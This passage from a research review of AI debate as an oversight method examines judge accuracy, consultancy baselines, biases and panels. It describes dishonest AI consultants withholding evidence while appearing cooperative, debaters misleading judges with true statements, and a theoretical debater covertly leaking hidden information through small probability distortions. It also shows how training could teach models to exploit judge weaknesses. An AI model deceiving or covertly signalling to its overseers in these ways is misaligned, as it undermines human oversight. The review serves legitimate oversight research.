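| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

Debate did better than consultancy in every row, but its lead shrank from nearly 13 points for the weakest model to less than one point for the strongest. A weak model's opponent is usually right more often than the weak model, so some of the larger gains may come from the judge hearing a better answer, whether or not the arguments helped.

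The judge couldn't see the images, but it was a 32-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning, while the debaters had 7 billion parameters. Given a good description of a mathematics problem, it might have solved the problem itself. The table compares debate with the models' own answers, not with a judge that read only the two descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the arguments added.

Adhikari and Lapata also found that most consultants convinced the judge much more often than they were right, whereas debaters won about as often as they were right. Part of this difference comes from the formats, because on a yes-or-no question only one of the two debaters is right and only one can win, but two consultants can each convince the judge.

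The researchers then trained models on the judge's written reasoning, without an answer key, and tested them on questions left out of the training. Training on the reasoning from debates raised the average score of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that hadn't taken part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on the reasoning from consultancies lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision's average rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy.

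### Has a model lied about a picture?

In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues used debate to decide whether another model had been deceptive. They count a response as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model saw, as shown by the model's own reasoning. In one case, a user who cares about space asks for a description of a kitchen. The model notes in its reasoning that a wide-angle lens makes the room look larger than it is, but tells the user that the kitchen is very spacious.

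As in most earlier experiments, the debaters had assigned sides. One argued that the response was deceptive and the other that it wasn't. But the judge could see the picture, the response and the reasoning, so nothing was hidden. The same was true of the image task, one of the nine tasks Kenton and colleagues used. The debaters supported their arguments by zooming in on part of the picture, drawing boxes on it or estimating distances.

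Human experts' labels served as the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched those labels on 582 cases, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for a judge who gives the same verdict every time and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Single judge | Majority vote of three | Debate in words only | Debate with visual evidence |
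|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 (0.30) | 59.0 (0.27) | 73.5 (0.43) | 76.0 (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 (0.48) | 80.0 (0.52) | 79.9 (0.46) | 82.2 (0.52) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 (0.41) | 77.5 (0.45) | 74.5 (0.42) | 80.0 (0.50) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6 (0.35) | 69.2 (0.40) | 72.0 (0.43) | 77.3 (0.49) |

Debate with visual evidence had the highest accuracy for all four models, but some of the gains are smaller than they look. The error rates that Fang and colleagues report for single judges imply that about 71% of the responses were deceptive. A judge who called every response deceptive would therefore have been more accurate than GPT-4o working alone, which missed half of the deceptive ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate had no higher kappa than a majority vote. Room for improvement was also limited, since independent human raters agreed with the experts' labels only 85% of the time.

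Adding visual evidence to text-only debate raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. On a separate set of questions about the safety of responses, where the pictures mattered less, it lowered accuracy for two of the four models.

The choice of visual tool affected accuracy for Qwen but made little difference for GPT-4o. In two-round debates between two Qwen debaters, accuracy was 73.3% with only zoom, 69.9% with only depth estimation, and 68.4% with every tool. The researchers think the wider choice distracted the model. Zooming in also shows the judge real pixels, while a depth estimate comes from another model and may be wrong. With 582 cases, though, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

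## Claims on which judges already hold beliefs

Most debate experiments use invented stories so that judges start with no opinion about the answer. People who supervise real AI systems will often already have an opinion, and it will sometimes be wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could then lead a judge to side with whichever debater agrees with them. Two studies asked judges for their opinion before and after a debate, which can show whether the debate corrected mistaken opinions.

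### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

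Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were. Three rounds followed with either one consultant or two opposing debaters, and the judge could ask questions. GPT-4o, now an old model, played all these roles, and the consultant defended the correct answer about half the time. The speakers could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, but the judges couldn't look at the sources. These are the judges' accuracy rates, in per cent, from 448 sessions of each kind:

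| Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 | 55.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 70.1 |

Judges were right ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy (p < 0.01), and their confidence was also more reliable. Their Brier score, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

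Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about seven points more accurate than they were at the start. Rahman and colleagues stress that debate helped mainstream judges most, based on its lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

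The judges' general views were also a weak predictor of who would be wrong. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges. For example, someone who distrusts masks may readily accept that cloth ones work badly. It is more useful to follow the judges who got the particular claim wrong at first to find out whether debate corrects mistaken judges.

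Another problem is that the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful than the consultancy judges. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The experiment covers ten topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that tend to go with them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights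 in the 1970s and lean towards the false alternative, that the government only funded exploratory research. No subject experts checked the 100 pairs.

Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to argue from the matching general belief. Of the 507 participants, 92 read a debate and then answered the same question again, and 80 did so after questioning a consultant. The others took part in variants, including panels of judges. These are the accuracy rates before and after, in per cent:

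| Judge's general belief | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60.4 → 58.3 | 61.7 → 70.2 |
| False | 37.5 → 34.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| All | 51.25 → 48.75 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

The main reported result is a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests) and no improvement with consultancy.

The percentages imply that 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give 46 on average, and the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 47% to 67%, so the judges were not clearly better than chance after the debate. They also started below chance, so some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. But guessing can't explain all of it, because 19 of the 23 judges who changed their answer switched to the correct one.

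Two other groups also read a debate and gave individual verdicts before discussing it with other judges. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 verdicts were correct before the debate (48.5%) and 190 were correct after it (58.6%). Accuracy after the debate is clearly better than chance, but the gain is ten points, compared with sixteen for the first group alone.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the headline result suggests. The paper directly compares the two only for a model judge, not for people, and finding a significant gain under one protocol but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. Judges were right in 53 of 92 cases after debates and 39 of 80 after consultancies, a lead of nine percentage points for debate (95% interval about −6 to 24). Judges improved by 19 points more after debates than after consultancies (about 2 to 36), but this depends on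 the debate group having started ten points lower.

Judges with a false general belief improved the most, from 9 correct out of 45 to 20, which was still less than half. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The interval, from 49% to 67%, is too wide to determine whether it does.

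### Correcting mistakes and preventing them

The published percentages from both studies make it possible to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Claims | Protocol | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
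| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Far fewer judges abandoned a correct answer with debate than with consultancy, but debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges in either study.

The COVID-19 consultancies suggest why. When the judge was wrong and the consultant defended the truth, the judge adopted the correct answer in 62 of 83 sessions, or 75%, a much higher rate than in debates, where an opponent defended the judge's mistake. But when the judge was right and the consultant defended the falsehood, the judge gave up the correct answer in 71 of 140 sessions, or 51%. An opponent makes both honest and dishonest speakers less persuasive. On this evidence, debate is better at protecting people from a misleading advisor than at correcting people who are mistaken, and an advisor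 who was nearly always right would correct more people without an opponent.

Some of the protection in the COVID-19 study may come from selecting careful judges, who would be harder to mislead under any protocol. The science study shows the same pattern with different people, although the numbers are small. Neither study had a group that answered twice with nothing in between, so it's unclear how many judges would have changed their answers anyway.

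### Believing that the AI is usually right

Judges may also have an opinion about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, researchers told 106 freelancers that a model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

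GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

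The participants had treated their failure to find counter-evidence as support for the model. A debate might prevent this, because the opponent has a reason to find the counter-evidence and show it to the judge. GPT-4's suggestions were a poor substitute for an opponent. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

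An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to a debate. In it, 192 people each answered four questions of the same kind with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half of them also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, though the arguments did not respond to each other. This half were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Only those who hadn't read the arguments did significantly worse than the model. The arguments may have helped slightly, but neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answers.

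The comparison was, in effect, with open consultancy. The researchers say they know of no published test in which an oversight method beat that baseline with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues got their positive results with model judges.

The team also re-examined an influential result in favour of human–AI teamwork. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. On the MMLU exam questions, however, longer conversations went with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

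People may therefore have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 55%, while a model scores 70% on every kind of question. If the person defers whenever they don't know, their combined score is 82% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70), which is higher than either score alone, even though the person never checks the model's answers. The person accepts every error the model makes on the questions they can't answer.

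The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because difficult questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The team found no such pattern on the QuALITY stories, where people had too little time to read the text and would rarely have known the answer. But the example shows why an experiment has to demonstrate that a person catches an AI assistant's errors, as well as that the two together outperform each of them alone.

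### Giving a model judge a belief

Both studies of debate repeated their tests with language models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges profiles with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters also knew the profile, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. The human participants were right after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a profile after 69.8%. The researchers see these results as a sign that judges with profiles could help supervise advanced AI systems.

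The profiles didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like a person, however. It reached the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancies, the profiles raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. It isn't clear why the profiles improved accuracy. The judge was also the same model as the debaters and may have already known many of the facts.

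The team also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only on model judges, so the results don't show how debate affects people with strong views on the climate. Misleading consultants greatly reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge could have reached that accuracy by calling every claim true.

In the science study, models knew most of the answers before the debate. To create mistaken judges, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate:

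| Judge | No belief given | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

When judges were not assigned a belief, only GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge that also took part in consultancies, was right 76.6% of the time after them and 78.9% after debates, and a direct test found no difference between the two. Three small open models became less accurate, mostly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Among judges given the false belief,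 GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 became even less accurate after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o recovered a little.

For the last column, the instructions told each model to answer as someone with a false belief, though it still had the correct information, as its scores in the first column show. A person with a false belief lacks that information or distrusts it, so the column does not show how stubborn a misinformed judge is. The instructions also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that these demands may conflict, and that some of the results may reflect how each model resolved the conflict.

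The debates may also have made the role easier to play. Each debater had to argue from one of the general beliefs, so the transcript showed which statement went with which belief. A model playing a role could use this to pick the answer that fit its assigned belief. That would explain why GPT-5.2 moved closer to its assigned belief in both cases, reaching 99.5% with the true belief and 5.6% with the false one.

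Before a debate, people's answers about a specific statement also matched their general belief less often (67% of the time) than those of models with an assigned belief (87%). The researchers tried other ways to instill beliefs in the small models, such as adjusting a model's internal activity to resemble that of a character likely to hold the belief. Used alone, this adjustment barely instilled the false belief in two of the three models, and it damaged the third one's knowledge of the correct answers.

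### When debaters have beliefs too

A debater with an assigned answer may have to argue against what it believes. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared how persuasive models were when they argued for and against their prior beliefs on subjective questions, which have no answer key. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their beliefs. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a belief in a language model, so this result depends on how the team measured beliefs.

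Models sometimes abandon the position they are assigned, as Khan and colleagues had noticed when choosing their prompts. In a small course project, *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 50 questions. When the prompts cast the models as experts in mathematics or physics, debaters assigned wrong answers sometimes admitted the error or proposed working out the answer together. One wrote, "As a mathematician, I must uphold mathematical truth." The later study of unfamiliar science therefore prohibited its consultants from conceding.

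These findings suggest another reason why the correct side tends to win in debate experiments. Capable models usually believe the correct answer, so the debater defending it is usually arguing sincerely. If sincerity provides part of the advantage, that part would go to the wrong side on questions where the model is mistaken. It might also shrink if training to win taught models to argue equally well against their own beliefs. Subjective questions can't settle this, because they have no correct answers to check the judge against.

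## How false answers win, and which judges and aids resist them

Accuracy rates don't explain why judges go wrong, so Michael and colleagues reviewed every session with human experts that ended in a wrong verdict (24 debates and 25 consultancies) and labelled the mistakes. The table gives the percentage of these sessions that received each of the main labels. A session could receive more than one.

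| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52 |
| The honest speaker didn't use important evidence | 46 | 20 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest speaker | 38 | 20 |
| The dishonest speaker played to a false intuition | 29 | 24 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25 | 8 |
| The honest speaker didn't answer the opponent | 21 | 0 |
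| The judge misread the question | 17 | 4 |
| The judge relied on the honest speaker's superficial behaviour | 13 | 8 |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13 | 4 |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8 | 4 |
| The honest speaker said something false and got caught | 8 | 4 |

Consultancies failed mainly because consultants withheld evidence. Assuming half the consultants were dishonest, about 19 of the 25 failures involved a dishonest one, and in 13 of those the judge never obtained the key evidence. Khan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language model consultants.

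The consultancy about "The Cool War" shows how a consultant can withhold evidence while appearing helpful. The consultant answered almost every request and supplied long quotations about two spies who have had surgery to look like each other. The consultant even quoted the line where Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, which means little to a judge who doesn't know that he later leaves it in a stolen car. When the judge asked for the best case for the other answer, the consultant called it a "tough sell". The consultant also described the story as confusing and vague, which gave the judge a reason not to expect better evidence.

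In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but the judge has to notice it. In the debate about the same story, the honest debater's first speech quoted a line about the police finding a cache of small arms. The judge replied that this debater hadn't mentioned arms, and leaned towards the wrong answer. The debater objected, and the judge later admitted the mistake. If the judge had stopped after the first round, they would have got the question wrong.

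In 8 of the 24 failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in these situations. This would be easy to add, but they labelled only wrong verdicts, so we don't know how many correct verdicts also came after a single round.

Michael and colleagues also find it encouraging that honest debaters overlooked useful evidence in 46% of failed debates, since more skilled debaters should do this less often. But more skilled debaters would also lie better, and reinforcement learning could teach models lies that these students never thought of. The review could not measure how often a dishonest debater lost by overlooking a tactic that would have worked. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes are hard to identify, because the reviewer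 has to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

Punishing lies more harshly wouldn't always help the honest side. In the 2018 proposal, a judge would automatically vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Their judges still usually voted against a debater who told an obvious lie, but in two of the failed debates the honest debater was the one caught saying something false. At least one honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

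### True statements that mislead

The OpenAI team found in 2020 that a debater could lead a judge to a wrong answer using only true claims. Verified quotations don't prevent this. Pashkov's remark about favouring a disturbance near the United States is genuine, and it came up in all four published sessions about "The Cool War". The human debater and the human consultant used it to support the wrong answer. The AI consultant used it to support the correct answer, and the two AI debaters each said it supported their own side.

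The AI consultant then quoted several passages about a plan to bring a writer to Stockholm. None of them mentioned the Cubans, yet the judge went from 50% to 99% confidence in the correct answer. This counts as a success in the accuracy figures, although the judge had seen very little evidence on the question.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a subtler problem, in which the judge reaches the correct verdict but the debater also uses the debate for another purpose. Their debater maximises

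Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning, Ψ measures success at a hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. The debater must also keep its expected score on the official task above a set threshold. If many different arguments would win, it can choose the claims, the wording and the order that best serve the hidden aim.

In one form of debate with cross-examination, a debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and the opponent may challenge any report. The judge then estimates the challenged probability by repeated sampling and rules against the debater if the report is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is 150 times K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. If K is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.0017. When the true probability is 0.5, the debater could therefore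 report 0.501 to hint at one thing or 0.499 to hint at another, and would normally survive a challenge.

The debater's hidden aim in this example is to reveal information about an unrelated fact, Q. Holland and colleagues measure success as the mutual information between Q and everything the judge sees, given the original question, which is zero if the debate reveals nothing about Q. Each small distortion reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent also look for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This leaves the debater less room to distort but gives the judge more work.

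The analysis is purely mathematical and involves no human or model judges. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the debater conveys, not whether the judge comes to believe something false, and their result doesn't explain any of the wrong verdicts described above. But it undermines the assumption that a debate with a correct verdict must have been harmless.

### People and models as judges

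In Khan and colleagues' study of hidden stories, people judged more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo under every protocol, but they were also more accurate unaided. Debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 points, while consultancy raised people's by 18 and the model's by only 6. By this rough comparison, people were better than the model at judging a single advisor's arguments but no better at learning from a debate.

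Other studies don't show a general advantage for human judges. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people and GPT-4o were both right about 70% of the time. On the unfamiliar science topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the leading models were more accurate than people after a debate, but the models already knew most of the answers. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more.

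Judges' individual skill also matters, apparently more in some formats than in others. In Michael and colleagues' statistical model, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below average in about 80%. For consultancies with GPT-4, the figures are about 97% and 52%, but these are very uncertain because they come from only 76 sessions.

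One reason for the wide range may be that some judges learned to expose GPT-4's lies by asking it to summarise the whole story or argue for the other answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues think that judges could be sure GPT-4 was lying when it lied clumsily, but could never fully rule out a lie when it was honest. Judges would lose this advantage with a model that lied more skilfully.

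Developers could also keep only the verdicts in which judges are confident. In the science study, judges were right 61.3% of the time across the debates included in this analysis. They were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that standard. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had practised giving calibrated probabilities, were right much more often when they were confident.

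### Biases towards position, length and familiar models

Model judges often favour a debater for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as which one comes first in the transcript. Khan and colleagues found strong biases of this kind, so they had each model judge every debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time.

Averaging the verdicts from the two orders keeps a position bias from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't make the judge any better. In the science study, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 41 percentage points more often when the correct side came first, so its verdict must have changed with the order on at least that share of the questions. By judging every question in both orders, a developer can detect these changes without knowing the correct answers and discard the affected verdicts, though this doubles the number of judgments.

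Speaking order can also matter, since the second debater can respond to the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites earlier evidence that this makes judges favour the second speaker, so its debaters wrote at the same time. Kenton and colleagues found that taking turns made little difference to accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a bias towards the second speaker helps the correct side as often as the wrong one when the order is random.

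Model judges also tend to favour longer arguments, as Parrish and colleagues' human judges did. Experiments usually reduce this problem with word limits, but a debater who uses the whole allowance may still have a small advantage over one who doesn't.

There is less evidence that model judges favour their own family. In the 2024 debates about school mathematics, two of the judges seemed to, but GPT-4o did not. A useful precaution is to test the debaters on judges from other families, as Khan and colleagues did.

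### Quotations, questions and practice

Quotations have the best record of any aid. They helped both Parrish and colleagues' human judges and Khan and colleagues' model judge, and neither gained anything more from the arguments. Verifying the quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater can still leave out the next line of the story.

The evidence for letting judges ask questions is weaker. Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, who already had opponents to challenge them. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge's questions are the only protection against a false answer. The failures in "The Cool War" and similar sessions show how hard it can be to ask the right questions.

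Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions in which participants discussed how to do better. They advised judges to:

- ask for the text around particular quotations, by line number
- ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned, even at random
- describe how the other answer might be true and make the consultant disprove it
- ask for evidence against the other answer, because a consultant asked for evidence in its favour can simply say there isn't any

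Dishonest consultants also got advice, for example to seem cooperative when the judge became suspicious. The researchers didn't measure whether any of this advice worked. Feedback that trains both sides could also leave judges' accuracy unchanged.

Practice alone apparently made Parrish and colleagues' crowd workers slightly better at the task in general, but not at using the arguments.

Developers can also train a model judge, but in the 2026 pixel games this removed debate's advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues also warn that a model judge trained on correct answers might learn to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate, and so stop rewarding good arguments. They suggest training it to predict human verdicts instead, though they aren't sure this would solve the problem.

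### When a few fact-checks make a judge worse

An experiment in April 2026 found that judges did worse when they could check some of the debaters' claims. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, and the experimenter generated 106 questions that each required several facts from a description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, read the description and debated each question three times. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

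The judge couldn't read the description, but it could put a limited number of questions to a fact-checker, which was another copy of the 70B model. It had to ask whether the text supported a particular claim from the debate, and the checker replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". These are the percentages of debates that the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
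|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | – |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the checker rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed", but the checker replied "no". The judge then lost confidence in the honest debater's case.

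About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened in a different way. The judge checked an irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better argument. In both situations, the judge gave far too much weight to the one claim it had happened to check.

The larger judge's increase from 6 losses in 318 debates to 30 is too big to be chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain. The perfect score with 20 checks doesn't establish that many checks are better than none, because it comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with no checks would be expected to lose fewer than one of them. A more careful fact-checker would probably have prevented many of the larger judge's mistakes.

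The questions may also have been too easy. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time with no access to the facts, and in the published example the correct answer contains precise details that the wrong one lacks. Without testing the judge on the questions alone, we can't tell how often it could have guessed the right answer from the wording.

Still, Boudreau and McCubbins saw something similar in people. A 50% chance of checking left students worse off on hard problems. Verified quotations are also partial checks, but they help, perhaps because a debater can respond to a misleading quotation. In the Llama experiment, the judge made its checks after the debate, so the honest debater could not explain a "no".

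### Panels of judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They also argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

The value of a jury depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If a trick fooled each judge 20% of the time, independently of the others, it would fool a majority of three judges about 10% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. But if all the judges shared the same weakness, the trick would still work 20% of the time, no matter how many judges there were.

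The science study tested panels of people and of models. For the votes by people, the researchers took participants who had read the same debate separately and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three. A weighted vote gives more weight to judges who are more confident. These are the percentages of correct group verdicts:

| Panel | Vote | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
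| Three people | Majority | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Three people | Weighted | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Weighted | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Weighted | 63.1 | 62.1 |

The gains for people were statistically significant (p = .028 for both), while those for models were not. The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% shows how much the debate helped groups. After a debate, the weighted vote was also about eight points more accurate than single judges, who were right 57.6% of the time. That difference estimates the benefit of using groups, but it is uncertain. With only 72 groups, the 95% interval for the weighted vote's accuracy runs from roughly 54% to 76%. The weighted vote also gave only two more correct verdicts than the simple majority vote, 47 to 45.

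The larger gain for groups is also what simple arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

When individual judges' accuracy is near 50%, each point they improve adds about 1.5 points to the majority's accuracy. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, which would give the groups a gain of about 19.5 points, and the actual gain was 19.4. Voting seems to have magnified the benefit of the debate without adding a separate one. If a debate made individual judges less accurate, voting would magnify that loss in the same way.

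The accuracy of the weighted vote after the debate depended heavily on the panel's composition. The vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members held the true general belief about a topic, but only 44.4% of the time when most held the false one. This fits the theoretical warning about shared errors.

The model panels were a poor test of whether more judges help. The researchers gave each copy of Claude a true or false belief, so that a bare majority (two to one or four to three) held the true belief in some panels and the false one in others. If every judge followed its assigned belief, half the panels would be wrong regardless of their size, so there was little reason to expect larger panels to be more accurate. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

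Discussion did little to improve human judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Discussion made panels of identical models conform. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges given the true belief also changed their answer more often than those given the false one (25.8% compared with 17.7%). The researchers suggest that wrong views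 may have been more persuasive, or that the judges committed more strongly to the false belief.

Panels did better when they combined different models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each judge a different demographic profile. Discussion raised the accuracy of these diverse panels, when they had seven judges, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could have been chance. But the diverse judges were at 61.3% before the debate, so about half of their gain only made up for what they had lost during it. The researchers varied the models and profiles together, so we can't tell which helped.

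The experiment didn't include diverse panels of models voting without discussion, which would have tested the case for juries more directly. The debaters also argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for claims that would fool most of a panel. Voudouris and colleagues consider resistance to that kind of search crucial, because jurors who do well on typical claims may still share a weakness that a determined debater could find.

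## Training debaters to win

Most debate experiments, including those in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, use models that haven't been trained to debate. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which a model argues against itself and earns a reward for winning. Training is the decisive test because it repeatedly rewards the model for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A judge that handles today's arguments well may do badly once a model has had thousands of chances to learn which arguments fool the judge.

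Suppose a judge accepts any solution that contains a certain phrase, and an untrained model uses that phrase once in 10,000 solutions. Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. Picking the best of 16 drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, would select a solution with the phrase about once in 600 attempts. Under reinforcement learning, each win with the phrase would make the model a little more likely to use it again, until it used the phrase all the time.

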